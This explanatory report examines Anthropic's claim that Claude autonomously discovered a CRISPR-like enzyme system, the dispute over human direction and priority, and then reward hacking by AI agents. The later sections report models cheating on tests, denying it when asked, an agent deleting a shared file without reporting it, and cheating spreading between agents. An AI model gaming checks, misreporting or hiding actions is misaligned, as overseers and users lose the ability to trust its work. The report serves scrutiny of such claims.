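In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeats beside the enzyme's gene resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

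*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave Claude a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions scored 3,564 candidate families and produced 19 reports for people to read. An agent found the repeats while following a side line of inquiry, when it read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme.

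Other statements describe a larger role for people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's statements that the search ran "without human intervention" but that in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". These statements can all be true, but someone who read only the announcement would probably underestimate the human role in the second phase.

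Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had made the finding first. In a *New York Times* story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

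Mestre later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Another biologist, Ilya Finkelstein, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

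Outsiders can settle some of this. Other biologists can check whether the repeats are in the viruses' DNA. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show what Mestre's team knew and when. But only Anthropic has the records that would show how the brief was worded, what the scientists knew when they wrote it, whether earlier searches had failed, and what was in the model's training data.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence that information passed from one team to the other, since the repeats are real and each team could have found them independently. The Copenhagen team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be much stronger evidence if it appeared in the agents' logs.

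How the enzyme was found hardly matters to a biologist who wants to study it, but it is crucial to a hospital or company deciding whether to buy a similar system. The buyer might expect similar results if one brief and a day of computing were enough. If experts who already knew where to look steered the search, a buyer without such experts should expect much less.

The find is also the best of many attempts, since the agents reduced thousands of candidates to 19 and Anthropic announced one. An agent's remark that the pattern was striking is therefore weak evidence. The laboratory work is better evidence because it came after the selection. It showed that the virus makes distinct short RNAs from the repeats, but not what those RNAs do or whether the enzyme is active. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports a biologist's view that finding an odd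 cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

### When the process aims at approval

The errors described so far were accidents, but a model can also learn to get a judge's approval without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An ordinary error rate can leave out the cheating runs because the judge marks them as successes.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on hacking exercises to measure how often they passed by cheating. A model passes an exercise by finding a hidden piece of text. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises, but they had cheated in 37.1 per cent of those passes, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes, their success rate was 26.1 per cent (41.5 × (1 − 0.371)). Warnings and an explicit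 list of forbidden behaviour reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's software.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable remedy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on similar tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

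The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

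| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Low rates of cheating add up over many steps. In a 20-step pipeline, a rate of 0.8 per cent per step gives a 15 per cent chance of cheating at least once, and a rate of 4.1 per cent gives a 57 per cent chance. These figures assume that every step offers as much temptation as these scenarios, and most steps in a research report probably offer less. The cheating may also be concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8 per cent. The officer should therefore ask which scenarios produced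 the cheating and whether they resemble the hospital's work.

A model can also mislead by leaving something out, as when the agent deleted the shared file and finished without a report. In a pipeline, an unreported obstacle can lead to a false finding. If the search model cannot open the manufacturer's page of safety notices and doesn't report the failure, the next model may write that the search found no safety notices. The officer can ask the supplier to make every step list what it tried and failed to do, and to pass that list on to the end of the pipeline.

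Training can teach a model to satisfy its grader without doing the task, because a shortcut that the grader mistakes for real work earns the same reward. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The officer should therefore ask which grader the supplier used in training, and use a different one for acceptance tests. Good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it detects no sign of a test.

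Cheating can also spread between the agents in a pipeline. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could read one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one.

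Rejecting the cheat only partly helped, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. How many of them were copying depends on how many would have cheated anyway, which ranged from very few to about a third across experiments. But when Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. A supplier should therefore keep rejected work in the records it gives the officer but hide it from the other agents.
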